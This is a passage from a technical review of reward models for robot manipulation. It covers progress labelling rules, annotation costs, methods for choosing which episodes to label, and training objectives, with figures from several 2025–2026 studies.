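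The cap and the 9 seconds came from more than 20 trials, some with deliberate failures, in which the team looked for the latest point at which a screw could still be lost. These values apply to only one of the nine subtasks. Setting values for the others as carefully would take more trials, and the annotation times below don't include that work. The rule also gives no credit for bringing the screw close to the hole if the last attempt at a subtask ends in failure. The attempt's end value is then 0, so every timestep in it gets 0.

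*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar marks with a gentler rule. During an error, progress falls no faster than it was rising before. Afterwards it rises in a straight line to the value due at the end of the stage. With equal shares for the nine subtasks, this rule would lower the airplane's progress from 6.2/9 to 5.7/9 during the 19 lost seconds. That is below the 6/9 due for the six subtasks still intact, yet a screw lost for half a second would barely lower progress at all. Gradual decline is less of a problem in the bottle-scanning task, which supplied most of the paper's marked errors, because errors there lasted only about 1.8 seconds on average. Grana's reset is a better fit for a single sudden loss, such as a dropped screw.

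### From progress to reward

Cao and colleagues define the reward as the change in progress from one timestep to the next. In the recording above, the first attempt adds 0.098 in total, the slip subtracts 0.098 in a single timestep, the detour with the drill adds 0, and the second attempt adds 0.111. The sum is 1/9, the value of one subtask, so a robot gains nothing by dropping the screw and picking it up again. Their policy chooses 20 timesteps of movement at once, so they add up the 20 changes, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per timestep. *Event2Reward* uses a similar difference, but multiplies the later progress value by the discount factor and adds the result to a separate reward for completing the task.

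When the height of the curve was the reward, holding the green block above the red one earned 0.80 per timestep on annotator B's scale, nearly as much as the 0.90 for leaving it stacked. With rewards based on changes in height, holding the block in place earns 0 and setting it down earns 0.10. Errors in the curve's level then matter less, but a false jump in predicted progress directly produces a false reward.

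### What the marks cost

The labelling study by Cao and colleagues, with 12 annotators and 100 episodes, also covered bad stretches marked without boundaries. The last column below converts the average times into hours for 100 three-minute episodes, or 300 minutes of video.

| What annotators provide | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision | Hours for 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
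| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 76% | 13.0 |
| Bad stretches only | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 90% | 7.0 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 96% | 5.5 |
| Boundaries and bad stretches | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 90% | 7.5 |

In the 13 hours that numerical scoring takes, annotators could mark boundaries and bad stretches in about 173 episodes, or boundaries alone in about 236. Marking both takes little longer than marking bad stretches alone, probably because annotators spend most of their time watching the video. These times exclude review. If two reviewers each watch every episode once at normal speed, they add 10 hours, which is more than the marking itself takes.

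Acceptance measures whether an annotation followed the written protocol, not whether it was correct. An annotator can mark every boundary in the proper form and still place one two seconds late. There are also fewer ways to break a protocol with fewer instructions, which may explain part of the gap between 96% and 76%. The study doesn't report whether two annotators marking the same episode would produce the same progress curve.

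The labeling times in *ARM* can also be compared per minute of video if one "sample" in its study was one towel-folding episode. Its dataset holds 972 such episodes in 20 hours, about 74 seconds each. On that assumption, the three-way labels took about 1.6 minutes per minute of video, close to the time for Grana's full set of marks. The boundaries took about 3.9 minutes, more than three times what Cao and colleagues measured for boundaries, perhaps because towel folding had eight stages in little more than a minute.

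Marking only the subtask boundaries is enough when an episode succeeds with no suboptimal or regressed stretch, because Grana's rule then draws a straight line through each subtask. Skipping the other marks saves about two hours for 100 three-minute episodes. But a success verdict isn't enough to identify these episodes. In the real-robot data for *Event2Reward*, 7,663 of 25,592 successful episodes (30%) contained a stall or a setback.

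The source of an episode is a better guide to whether it contains mistakes. Wang and colleagues found mistakes in 18 of 1,953 human demonstrations of parcel handling and in 66 of 959 demonstrations of bottle scanning. When a policy did the scanning and a person stepped in to correct it, 179 of 244 episodes contained mistakes. A project could therefore mark only stage boundaries in most demonstrations and use the time saved to mark bad stretches in the robot's own attempts.

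### Retraining ROBOMETER on the computed labels

Cao and colleagues tested whether Grana's labels improve what a network learns by training two versions of *ROBOMETER* on two assembly tasks, the airplane and a toy car. One version learned from *ROBOMETER*'s original type of progress label, which is based on elapsed time, and the other learned from Grana's. They also tested the released model without further training.

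Consistency was measured in two ways. The first compares a moment of good work with a moment of poor work on the same subtask, from different episodes, and checks whether the good one scores higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second checks whether the score drops within three seconds of a marked failure and is higher again at a later moment of good work.

| Labels used in training | Good above poor, airplane | Good above poor, car | Fall and recovery, airplane | Fall and recovery, car |
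|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.0% | 44.5% | 57.9% | 68.5% |
| Original type of label | 63.9% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Grana's labels | 83.8% | 87.0% | 70.2% | 84.9% |

Grana's labels gave the best result in every column. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because only the labels differ, and the gains between them range from 10.5 to 35.6 percentage points.

Chance on the fall-and-recovery test is about 60% rather than 50%. Cao and colleagues show that random scores pass with probability n/(n + 2), where n is the number of scores in the three-second window, and they scored the videos about once a second, so n is about 3. With elapsed-time labels, *ROBOMETER* performed at chance on the airplane and below chance on the car. Grana's labels improved its results clearly on the car and modestly on the airplane.

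The other measure uses only 12 moments of poor work per task. Both measures draw on the same kinds of human judgement as Grana's labels, so a model trained on those labels has an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise setbacks from a few marks, but weaker evidence that the computed curves have the right shape.

### What the rule assumes

Grana's formula needs a list of subtasks in a fixed order. The user supplies the list and may choose another valid order or divide the task into smaller steps, but progress then measures how far the robot has followed that particular procedure. A robot that correctly does step eight before step seven gets no credit for step eight until step seven is complete. Tasks in which some steps are unnecessary need another rule. In the parcel task, some parcels are already in the centre or have their label facing up, so Wang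 and colleagues credit those stages from the start of the episode.

The formula also gives every subtask the same credit. If the five stages of shirt folding had equal shares, a flattened shirt would score 0.60 instead of 0.35. Grabbing the shirt, which takes 5% of the time, would earn as much as folding it, which takes 55%, so each second of grabbing would earn eleven times as much as a second of folding. Weighting stages by average duration avoids this imbalance but gives slow stages more credit simply because they are slow. Neither method measures how much a stage contributes to success, and the annotators' marks aren't enough to determine it.

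Finally, the formula assumes that completed work stays completed, which is reasonable for a wing that sits firmly on the airplane but not for a grasp. Suppose stacking has two subtasks, grasping the green block and placing it on the red one. If the block slips during the second subtask, the rule resets only that subtask and leaves progress at 1/2, even though the gripper is empty and the block is in the basket, as at the start of the episode, when progress was 0. If grasping and placing are a single subtask, the slip returns progress to 0, as it should. Subtask boundaries therefore belong at points where the result will hold even if the robot drops whatever it picks up next.

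## Choosing which episodes and moments to label

For stacking, DeepMind's annotators labelled only about 3% of the stored episodes. The reward model scores the rest by their resemblance to that sample, so its scores for behaviour that no annotator saw are unreliable. Choosing episodes takes much less time than labelling them, and a good choice can make the same hours of labelling much more useful.

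### Demonstrations first, then the robot's own attempts

Projects usually label demonstrations first, which are easy to judge and contain many high-reward timesteps, and then the robot's own attempts. Cabi and colleagues followed this order and also labelled episodes from earlier tasks, to cover situations missing from demonstrations of the new task. For example, an old lifting episode may show the gripper closing on the blue block, which a stacking reward must score low.

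In a smaller experiment, the same team taught a robot to insert a USB key into a computer port. Annotators first sketched 100 demonstrations. The robot then practised while a person sketched some of its attempts, about 65 in each of three runs. About two in five sketches therefore came from the robot's own attempts. Average success passed 80% within eight hours. The team did no run without the extra sketches, so it is unclear how much those sketches contributed.

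### What successes alone cannot teach

If every labelled stacking episode succeeds, the labels can fit more than one rule. In each episode, the gripper carries the green block to the red one and opens there, and the labels rise. A network can reproduce these labels by detecting whether the green block rests on the red one, or equally well by detecting whether the gripper has opened above the red block, wherever the green block is. The two rules give different rewards only when an empty gripper opens above the red block, which no labelled episode shows. Another thousand successes would not distinguish between them, and a policy trained on the wrong rule could earn full reward without touching the green block.

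Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics groups should collect and publish examples of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour. One objection is that a reward model could instead estimate its own uncertainty and discount doubtful scores. They reply that it is very hard to work out from successes alone how often the model produces false positives, which are high scores for bad behaviour.

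One evaluation of current reward models used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. It measured how often three models ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human scores. The first, ReWiND, was trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. The second, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. The third, Robo-Dopamine, is a vision-language model further trained on progress labels.

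The three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts and spills some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The evidence that the models' rewards tend to be too high comes from examples like this, because a ranking score doesn't show whether a reward is too high or too low. Tool use also had only 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing, and may be harder to judge from video.

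Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for every timestep of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. GVL generated these rewards itself. It produced ten reward curves for each pair of attempts, and the team kept one whose totals agreed with a human's choice of the better attempt, so one comparison was enough to get a usable curve. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, and the team did not try adding successful examples instead, so some of the gain may come from having any example at all.

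### Four sources of failures

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) trained a reward model on failures and used it to train policies. It compared four sources of failures on five tabletop tasks, using the same successful robot demonstrations throughout.

| Source | How the failures arise | Episodes per task | Who grades them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | A person guides the arm by hand through a failure, resets the objects and replays the motion on camera | 5 | Person |
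| Rollouts | A pretrained policy, π0, attempts the task | 20 | Person |
| Human video | A person fails on purpose with bare hands | 20 | Person |
| Simulation | A script spoils a successful motion in a digital copy of the scene | 30 | Simulator |

Each episode has one partial-credit grade from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2. In simulation, the robot earns 0.2 for each of five milestones it reaches in order: touching the object, grasping it, lifting it, aligning it and finishing the task. An episode that ends after a secure grasp gets 0.4. For failed episodes, the grade is used as a progress label for the last frame only.

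The team adapted *ROBOMETER* separately to each source and used the adapted versions to improve π0 on three of the tasks. The reward for this training combined predicted progress with a human verdict on whether each episode had succeeded. The trained policies succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original *ROBOMETER* and in 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions, with the highest rate coming from kinesthetic teaching.

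The averages combine very different results across tasks, and correcting the reward matters far more where it is badly wrong than where it is already adequate. On cup stacking, π0 succeeded in 45% of trials before practice and only 5% after practising with the original *ROBOMETER*. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and *ROBOMETER* predicted progress of about 0.5 before the robot had moved a cup. On lid removal, practice with the original model led to 80% success, and practice with the adapted models led to between 70% and 100%.

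The ranking of the four sources is much less certain than the benefit of having failures. Each average covers only 60 trials, with 44 successes for the best source and 36 for the worst. Each reward also had only one training run per task.

The team also tested the reward models on 250 episodes from two other policies. With five episodes per task, all four sources helped, kinesthetic teaching most, and human video ranked episodes better than rollouts did. More episodes did not always help:

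- Ten rollouts per task worked as well as five kinesthetic episodes, but 20 were worse than no adaptation.
- Simulated failures helped up to ten per task. At 25 to 30, the model fell below the original.
- Human video gave about the same result at 5, 10 and 20.

Longer training, rather than the extra failures themselves, may explain these figures, because the number of training steps rose in proportion to the number of episodes. The additional steps may have damaged a model that was already good.

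Thiruvenkadam and colleagues estimate that a rollout takes about half as much effort to collect as a kinesthetic episode. By that estimate, ten rollouts take about as much effort as five kinesthetic episodes, and the two sets worked about equally well. A stored dataset makes rollouts more attractive, because the robot has already made them and they only need grading.

GVL, here running on GPT-4o, barely changed when its prompt included five graded episodes from any source. This conflicts with the position paper by Tian and colleagues, who used a newer model and got their largest gains with a reward for every timestep. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

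Scores on the 250 episodes also predicted robot performance only weakly. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.40 with policy success, which could be chance (p = 0.139). The team used these scores to choose the number of episodes for its robot experiments, so ten per task is a starting point and may not be the best number.

### Asking about apparent successes

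A store may hold thousands of episodes, and an annotator who picks them at random will spend much of the time on ones that the model already scores correctly. Singh and colleagues had the system choose which images to label. Their user first supplied 80 images of the finished task, and a network learned to estimate the probability that an image showed success. The robot practised with the logarithm of this probability as its reward. Every 250 or 500 timesteps, the system showed the user one recent image to label as complete or incomplete.

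Singh and colleagues chose to label the image with the highest predicted probability of success. Practice drives the robot towards high rewards, so the damaging mistakes are failures to which the model gives high scores. The usual rule in active learning, the study of which examples to label, is to choose the example that the model is least sure of. That may be an image with a probability of 0.5, but practice does little to push the robot towards such an image. Singh and colleagues found that the usual rule did not work well, though they give no figures comparing the two.

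The method combined the questions with automatic negatives, so the network treated every image from the robot's practice as a failure unless the user had labeled it a success. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Questions and automatic negatives | Questions only | Automatic negatives only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug onto coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
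| Drape cloth over box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put book on shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The 75 questions about the book covered 0.4% of the roughly 19,000 timesteps of practice. Neither the user's answers nor the automatic negatives were enough alone. The automatic negatives counted every real success during practice as a failure, and the yes answers corrected some of those errors.

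This robot was learning as it moved, so its policy kept producing new false positives for the user to correct. A stored dataset contains only the mistakes of earlier policies, so the same rule can find stored failures with high predicted rewards but not exploits that no policy has yet produced. This is one reason to label new rollouts after each round of training, especially those in which a policy has exploited the reward model.

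### Choosing which rewards to reveal

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose which rewards to label when there is no reward model. The dataset covers a limited number of situations, and the learner can see the true reward in only as many of them as a budget allows. All other rewards count as zero, and offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on the result. The aim is to find the set of revealed rewards that gives the best policy.

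Trying every set of situations is impractical, since there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 out of 50. Adding one situation at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the policy most, came close to the best result. But each comparison requires training a policy and measuring its true performance, which on a robot would take far longer than labelling.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested simpler rules, and none was best in every environment. In a world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, revealing half the rewards at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1. Favouring the situations that were most common in the data gave 0.2, probably because it missed rare but important ones such as the doorway. On a path beside a cliff, with 30% of rewards revealed, the random rule gave an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 for favouring situations that the current policy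 visits.

The best sets all included the goal and points along the best route, situations just off the route from which the agent could recover, and, early on, traps and other places with penalties. In stacking, these would be the finished stack and the carry towards it, a block that lands off centre, and a block that falls out of reach. Penalties need early labels in this setup because an unlabelled trap counts as zero, the same as a harmless spot.

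In these small worlds, the same situation recurs exactly, so one revealed reward covers every visit to it. Camera images hardly ever repeat, so a project needs a reward model to extend a label from one image to similar ones. The best images to label then depend on which rewards the model still can't predict reliably.

### SURE: uncertainty along good routes

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) extended the problem to labels that train a reward model. They derived their method, SURE, from a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, assuming that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in a set of features.

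1. A list of numbers φ describes a timestep and its action. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.
2. The model's uncertainty at that timestep is σ, where σ² = φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ. The matrix Λ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by φφᵀ with each labelled timestep. Labelling similar timesteps therefore lowers σ, whatever the labels turn out to be.
3. The method subtracts a multiple α of σ from each prediction and replaces negative results with 0. With high probability, this cautious estimate is never above the true reward, and never below it by more than 2ασ.
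4. A policy trained on these estimates can fall short because the stored data are too thin to learn from, or because the estimates undervalue what the best policy does. Overvalued behaviour adds nothing to the shortfall, because the estimates don't exceed the true rewards.

Adding the two sources of loss gives the bound:

J(best) − J(learned) ≤ Γ(D) + [2α / (1 − γ)] · √E[σ²]

J is the expected return, as before. Γ(D) depends only on the stored dataset D, so no choice of labels can change it. E is an average over the timesteps that the best policy would visit. Labels therefore tighten the bound by reducing uncertainty at those timesteps.

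Nobody knows that route in advance, so SURE estimates it from the labels so far. It trains a policy on the current reward model and takes the stored timesteps with the highest predicted future reward as targets. For every unlabelled timestep, it then estimates how closely the policy's path from there would match the targets, using *successor features*, the discounted sum of the features expected along that path. After rescaling, these values make up 90% of a reachability weight ρ. The other 10% follows the distribution of the stored data, in case the early estimates are wrong. The score is

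score = ρ · σ² / (1 + σ²)

The next table applies it to two invented moments from stacking.

| Candidate | ρ | σ | σ² / (1 + σ²) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds the green block above the red one | 0.0040 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.00080 |
| Empty gripper presses against the basket wall | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.00022 |

SURE selects the held block, whereas a rule based on uncertainty alone would select the wall, which has little to do with stacking. Once similar labels have reduced σ for the held block to 0.2, its score falls to 0.00015 and the wall ranks first. A rule based on reachability alone would keep selecting the held block.

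Zhang and colleagues tested SURE on simulated tasks with the rewards removed. In two mazes, a point has to reach a goal, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged body has to run. Each run began with labels for 64 randomly chosen states and added 64 more at a time, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy after each batch. The table gives the share of states that needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return it achieves with every reward known, averaged over 50 runs.

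| Task | Stored timesteps | SURE | Best other method | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2 million | 0.20% | 0.32% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 4 million | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 200,000 | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

On the large maze, that is about 6,000 labels instead of 115,000. The best other method in the mazes was an existing technique that selects labels likely to show which of several good policies is best. In HalfCheetah, it was choosing by uncertainty alone. The advantage also depends on the target return. To reach 80% of full return in HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of states and uniform choice needed 0.36%, so careful selection helped mainly above that level. SURE also took about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice on the large maze.

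SURE's focus on good routes is compatible with the case for labelling failures because the cautious estimates in step 3 give low rewards to unfamiliar behaviour. An ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to do this and may give a strange failure a high reward. Overvalued behaviour then becomes a third source of the shortfall, and labels are also needed wherever the learned policy goes wrong. No selection rule can make up for gaps in the recordings. If no stored episode shows an empty gripper opening above the red block, someone has to record one.

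### Why human labels are different

In these experiments, a simulator supplied the exact reward for every label, and every label took the same effort. A human annotator judging one timestep has to open the video, find the moment and usually watch what came before. If that takes ten seconds, labeling 6,000 scattered timesteps takes about 17 hours. Uniform choice needs 115,000 labels, enough to fill about 576 full stacking episodes. An annotator could sketch reward curves for those episodes in 6 to 9 hours, at the 36 to 58 seconds per sketch that Rahtz and colleagues recorded. On these assumptions, labeling the scattered timesteps takes about twice as long, even though it requires only a nineteenth as many labels.

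That comparison overstates the value of labelling whole episodes, because neighbouring frames are alike. Suppose the gripper holds the block still for three seconds, giving 30 frames with nearly the same features and σ² = 0.25. By SURE's formula, labelling one frame lowers σ² to 0.20, and labelling all 30 lowers it to 0.03. The 30 labels together remove only about 4.4 times as much uncertainty as the first one alone. The 576 episodes would therefore give the model less information than 115,000 scattered timesteps, but nobody has measured how much less.

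Isolated labels are also less useful to the reward model of Cabi and colleagues, which learns mainly from the order of timesteps within an episode, because a single labelled timestep has nothing to be compared with. Annotators also use the rating scale differently, which shifts all the values in a curve together. SURE's bound allows for random noise in each label, but not for an annotator who scores a whole episode too generously.

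Uncertainty is also harder to estimate for robot video. A few numbers describe the position and speed of a point in a maze, and 17 describe HalfCheetah's body. For camera images, a network has to learn the features. If those features don't distinguish a block resting on another from a block held just above it, labelling either one will make σ low for both.

### A version for batches of episodes

A method for selecting what human annotators label could choose whole episodes and refit the model once per batch. The procedure below is an untested suggestion that combines parts of these methods. It assumes that annotators have already labelled a first set of randomly chosen demonstrations and some failed attempts.

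1. Compute ρ and σ for every stored timestep, using features from the current reward model.
2. For each episode, estimate how much labelling all of it would reduce uncertainty across the store, giving more weight to timesteps with high ρ. Divide by the minutes that the annotation should take.
3. Choose the episode with the highest result and update σ as if its labels had arrived. This is possible because σ depends on which timesteps have labels, not on their values. Then recompute the results and choose the next episode, until two thirds of the batch is full. The updates keep the batch from filling up with near-copies of one episode.
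4. Fill half of the remaining third with the recent rollouts that have the highest predicted rewards, following Singh and colleagues. These may expose mistakes that the model makes with confidence, which σ would miss.
5. Fill the rest with random episodes, and set their labels aside to check the model's accuracy on the store as a whole.
6. Have annotators label the batch, then refit the reward model, train a new policy and add its rollouts to the store before choosing again.

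A batch of 60 episodes would have 40 chosen by score, 10 apparent successes and 10 chosen at random. These proportions are guesses. DeepMind used two or three rounds per task, which suggests that refitting between rounds would be manageable for a project, but SURE took more than 90 rounds to collect 6,000 labels on the large maze.

A fair test would have the same annotators spend equal hours labeling with this procedure and labeling a random mix of demonstrations and rollouts, then compare the resulting policies on the robot. The hours should include opening videos and checking labels, since a method that needs fewer labels may still take more time.

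## Fitting the reward model to the labels

The reward model's loss function and inputs should both match the labels. A network trained to fit reward curves value by value also picks up the differences between annotators' scales. If the network sees only one image at a time, it can't learn labels that depend on what happened earlier.

### What the network takes in

Cabi and colleagues give their reward network the camera images and joint readings from a single timestep. One layer reduces each image to 64 pairs of coordinates, which record where certain visual features appear. This suits stacking, where the reward depends on the green block's position relative to the red one. The network combines the coordinates with the joint readings and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the same range as the sketches.

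A single timestep is enough to predict progress when the image shows how far the task has advanced, but not when the task repeats similar steps. Suppose a robot has to press a button three times. The three presses look the same, but progress after them is 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under squared error, a single-frame network's best prediction is 2/3 every time. Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress models therefore treats progress as a hidden state that depends on history, not as a property of an image. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in long household tasks, where it affects the choice of the next action, and addresses it by giving the policy earlier images and an estimate of task progress.

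Many newer reward models take a short sequence of images. For SARM, Chen and colleagues use the first image of the episode and eight recent images spaced one second apart. They varied the number and spacing of the recent images and tested each version on the same 36 shirt-folding attempts as before.

| Recent images | Time covered | Attempts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 8 s | 30 |
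| 8 | about 8 s | 35 |
| 12 | about 8 s | 34 |
| 8 | about 4 s | 27 |
| 8 | about 16 s | 28 |

Images half a second apart are too alike to add much, and images two seconds apart can miss a whole event. The scores with eight and twelve images differ by a single attempt, which could be chance. Adding the wrist cameras left the score at 35 and tripled the data to load, but the overhead camera already shows the whole shirt. A second view is more likely to help with stacking, where the gripper can hide the block. The paper's text reports a modest benefit from joint readings, but its table shows the opposite, so their value for this task is unclear.

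An eight-second window of images doesn't include a button press from twenty seconds ago, so Wang and colleagues instead give their model a small memory for each camera. The model updates this memory at every new frame and keeps it throughout the episode.

Later images can help too. *ARS* (2026) gives the example of a grasp that looks secure but can only be confirmed when the robot lifts the object. A stored dataset includes the rest of the recording, so the reward model can use later images. Cao and colleagues do this with eight timesteps from around the moment being scored. *Event2Reward* uses only current and earlier images, because its model also scores robots while they practise.

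A network that takes a sequence of images may learn to estimate elapsed time instead of progress. Chen and colleagues make this harder by marking the position of only the first image in the sequence. A single-frame network has no such shortcut, so it is safer for a task like stacking, where one image usually shows the progress.

### Four training objectives

The simplest objective is squared error, (ŷ − y)², where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. It works well when a fixed rule computes the labels, as in SARM, because small random errors average out. When annotators use different scales, squared error trains the model to predict averages of their labels, which are values that no annotator gave.

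The usual objective for success-frame labels is cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of success, the penalty is −log p on a success frame and −log(1 − p) on any other. A prediction of 0.5 on a success frame gives a penalty of 0.69, while a prediction of 0.01 gives 4.6. Because the labels are binary, annotators can't disagree about scale. If they disagree about when success begins, the best prediction for the disputed frames is the share of annotators who marked them as successes. A wrong label harms training more when the network is confident and correct, because the penalty is then very large.

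Cross-entropy also works for progress if the network predicts a probability for each of several bins between 0 and 1. With a bin at every tenth, a label of 0.34 becomes a target of 60% on 0.3 and 40% on 0.4. *ROBOMETER* uses ten bins, and *Event2Reward* uses 101.

A network with bins can represent two possibilities at once. Suppose the images fit one stage at 0.25 and another at 0.75 about equally well. Training with squared error pushes the prediction towards 0.50, which is wrong in either case. A network with bins can instead put 45% on 0.25 and 55% on 0.75. But *ROBOMETER*, *Event2Reward* and Grana all convert the bins back to one number by taking the mean, which here is 0.525 and again matches neither stage.

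Wang and colleagues instead choose the peak closest to the previous estimate. If the previous estimate was 0.27, the new one is 0.25, even though the other peak is higher. Estimated progress can still fall after a mistake if the network's output has a separate peak at the lower value. But an early wrong choice can persist for as long as the wrong peak does.

A ranking loss compares two timesteps of the same episode and penalises the network if its predicted rewards for them are in the wrong order or too close together. It suits reward sketches because annotators agree much more on order than on scale.

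| Objective | Labels it suits | Annotator errors it tolerates | Annotator errors that harm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Progress from a fixed rule | Small random errors | Different scales |
| Cross-entropy on success | Success frames | None of scale arise | Early, late or missing marks |
| Cross-entropy on bins | Progress from a fixed rule, with look-alike stages | Small random errors | Different scales |
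| Ranking within an episode | Reward sketches, marked events | Different scales | Moments in the wrong order |

### Ranking with a success threshold

Cabi and colleagues combine ranking with a threshold for success. Let s(x) be the sketched value at timestep x and r(x) the predicted reward. The ranking loss applies to two timesteps of one episode, x and x′, if the sketch puts x′ more than 0.2 above x:

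L_rank = max(0, r(x) − r(x′) + 0.1)

It is zero once the predictions have the right order and are at least 0.1 apart. The success loss applies to each timestep separately:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

Success frames should therefore score at least 0.9, and all others at most 0.7. The total is

L = L_rank + 10 · L_success

Both are hinge losses, so each is zero when its condition holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. For example, a finished stack might have a sketched value of 0.9 and a predicted reward of 0.60, while an earlier moment has a sketched value of 0.5 and a predicted reward of 0.55.

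1. The sketched values differ by 0.4, so the ranking loss applies. The predictions are in the right order but only 0.05 apart, which gives a ranking loss of 0.05.
2. The finished stack is 0.30 short of 0.9, so its success loss is 0.30. The earlier moment is below 0.7 and adds nothing.
3. The total is 0.05 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.05.

The success loss makes up almost all of the total loss, so training mainly raises the prediction for the finished stack. The ranking loss falls to zero once that prediction reaches 0.65, but the success loss keeps raising it until it reaches 0.9.

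When the success loss is zero, success frames score at least 0.2 above all others, which is more than the ranking loss requires. Two success frames are never ranked against each other, because the success band spans only 0.15. The ranking loss therefore matters mostly for frames where the task is unfinished, such as during reaching, grasping and carrying.

### What ranking repairs

Of the 15 pairs of timesteps, 12 differ by more than 0.2 in annotator A's invented sketch, and 10 of those 12 also do in B's. The other two pairs compare the finished stack with the block held above the red one, which the success loss already separates. So a network that completely satisfies one sketch also satisfies the other, although none of their values match.

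The thresholds also widen the reward gap between holding the block and leaving it stacked, which was only 0.10 on B's scale. A network that satisfies the losses assigns at most 0.70 to holding the block and at least 0.90 to the stack, so letting go raises the reward by at least 0.20.

### What ranking does not repair

If an annotator compresses the scale, the labels keep their order but can leave the ranking loss with no pairs to train on. For example, if the annotator draws every unfinished moment between 0.40 and 0.60, no two of those moments differ by more than 0.2, so the ranking loss for them is always zero. Stretching the curve before training would make these pairs usable again, but it would also exaggerate meaningless variations in episodes where nothing happens.

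The success threshold is an absolute height, so ranking doesn't correct for differences in scale between annotators. If one annotator draws success at 0.8, every finished stack in that annotator's sketches counts as a failure, and training pushes its predicted reward down to 0.7 or below, with a weight of ten. Other annotators' sketches push the predicted reward for nearly identical images up to 0.9.

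Between 0.7 and 0.9 the two penalties are equally steep, so the more common label determines where the success loss is lowest. For such images, the minimum is at 0.9 if two thirds of the labels are correct and at 0.7 if two thirds are wrong. A few careless sketches therefore do little damage, but one annotator who misunderstands the success band and labels most of a task can spoil the reward model. Flagging every successful episode whose curve never rises above 0.85 would catch this.

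The losses also do not force predictions to be low for bad behaviour. If the gripper wanders around the basket for a whole episode, the annotator might draw a flat line at 0.05. No two timesteps' labels then differ by more than 0.2, so the only requirement is that predictions stay at or below 0.7. A network could predict 0.65 throughout without penalty. In practice the prediction may be much lower, because these images resemble the early moments of other episodes, but the losses do not guarantee this. This could matter for the DeepMind data, which include many episodes of random gripper movement.

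### Stage first, then progress within it

If annotators have marked stages, the network can predict the stage and the progress within it separately. SARM has two models with the same design. The stage model learns by cross-entropy to recognise the current stage. The second model receives that stage as an input and learns by squared error to predict p̂, the progress within it. Chen and colleagues combine the two with the rule that produced the labels:

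ŷ = C + α · p̂

C is the total share of all earlier stages, and α is the share of the predicted stage. For a half-flattened shirt, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225.

A wrong stage prediction changes both C and α. If the stage model misclassifies flattening as folding and p̂ stays at 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.40 to 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625, although the shirt hasn't changed. That increase is more than the whole flattening stage contributes. When the reward is the change in progress, one misclassified image produces a large false reward, then an equally large false penalty when the stage is classified correctly again.

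A stage estimate can still improve progress predictions. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a stage model to recognise 21 general actions, such as pouring and pulling, so that it can serve many tasks. The progress model takes the predicted action as an input, instead of adding a fixed amount of progress for it, and also uses it to select the rule for combining the model's specialised parts. On ten tasks, the average squared error was 0.034 without any stage estimate, 0.026 with a stage estimate but a single combining rule for all actions, and 0.020 with the full design.

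### Learning from wrong choices

In Grana, a single vision-language model reads a written list of subtasks, selects the unfinished one and then estimates progress on it. The whole-task estimate is P = (k + p)/K, as in the labels, so choosing the wrong subtask shifts the estimate, as it does in SARM.

Cao and colleagues reduce this error by training the model on its own choices. During adaptation to a new task, the model selects a subtask, and its target for p depends on where that subtask comes in the order:

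- If the real current subtask comes later, the target is 1, because the selected one is already complete.
- If the selection is correct, the target is the progress label.
- If the real current subtask comes earlier, the target is 0, because the selected one hasn't started.

Suppose the robot is halfway through inserting the screw, the seventh of the airplane's nine subtasks. The correct estimate is 6.5/9, or 0.72.

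| Selected subtask | Estimate if p stays at 0.5 | Estimate with the trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Seventh (correct) | 6.5/9 = 0.72 | 6.5/9 = 0.72 |
| Eighth | 7.5/9 = 0.83 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

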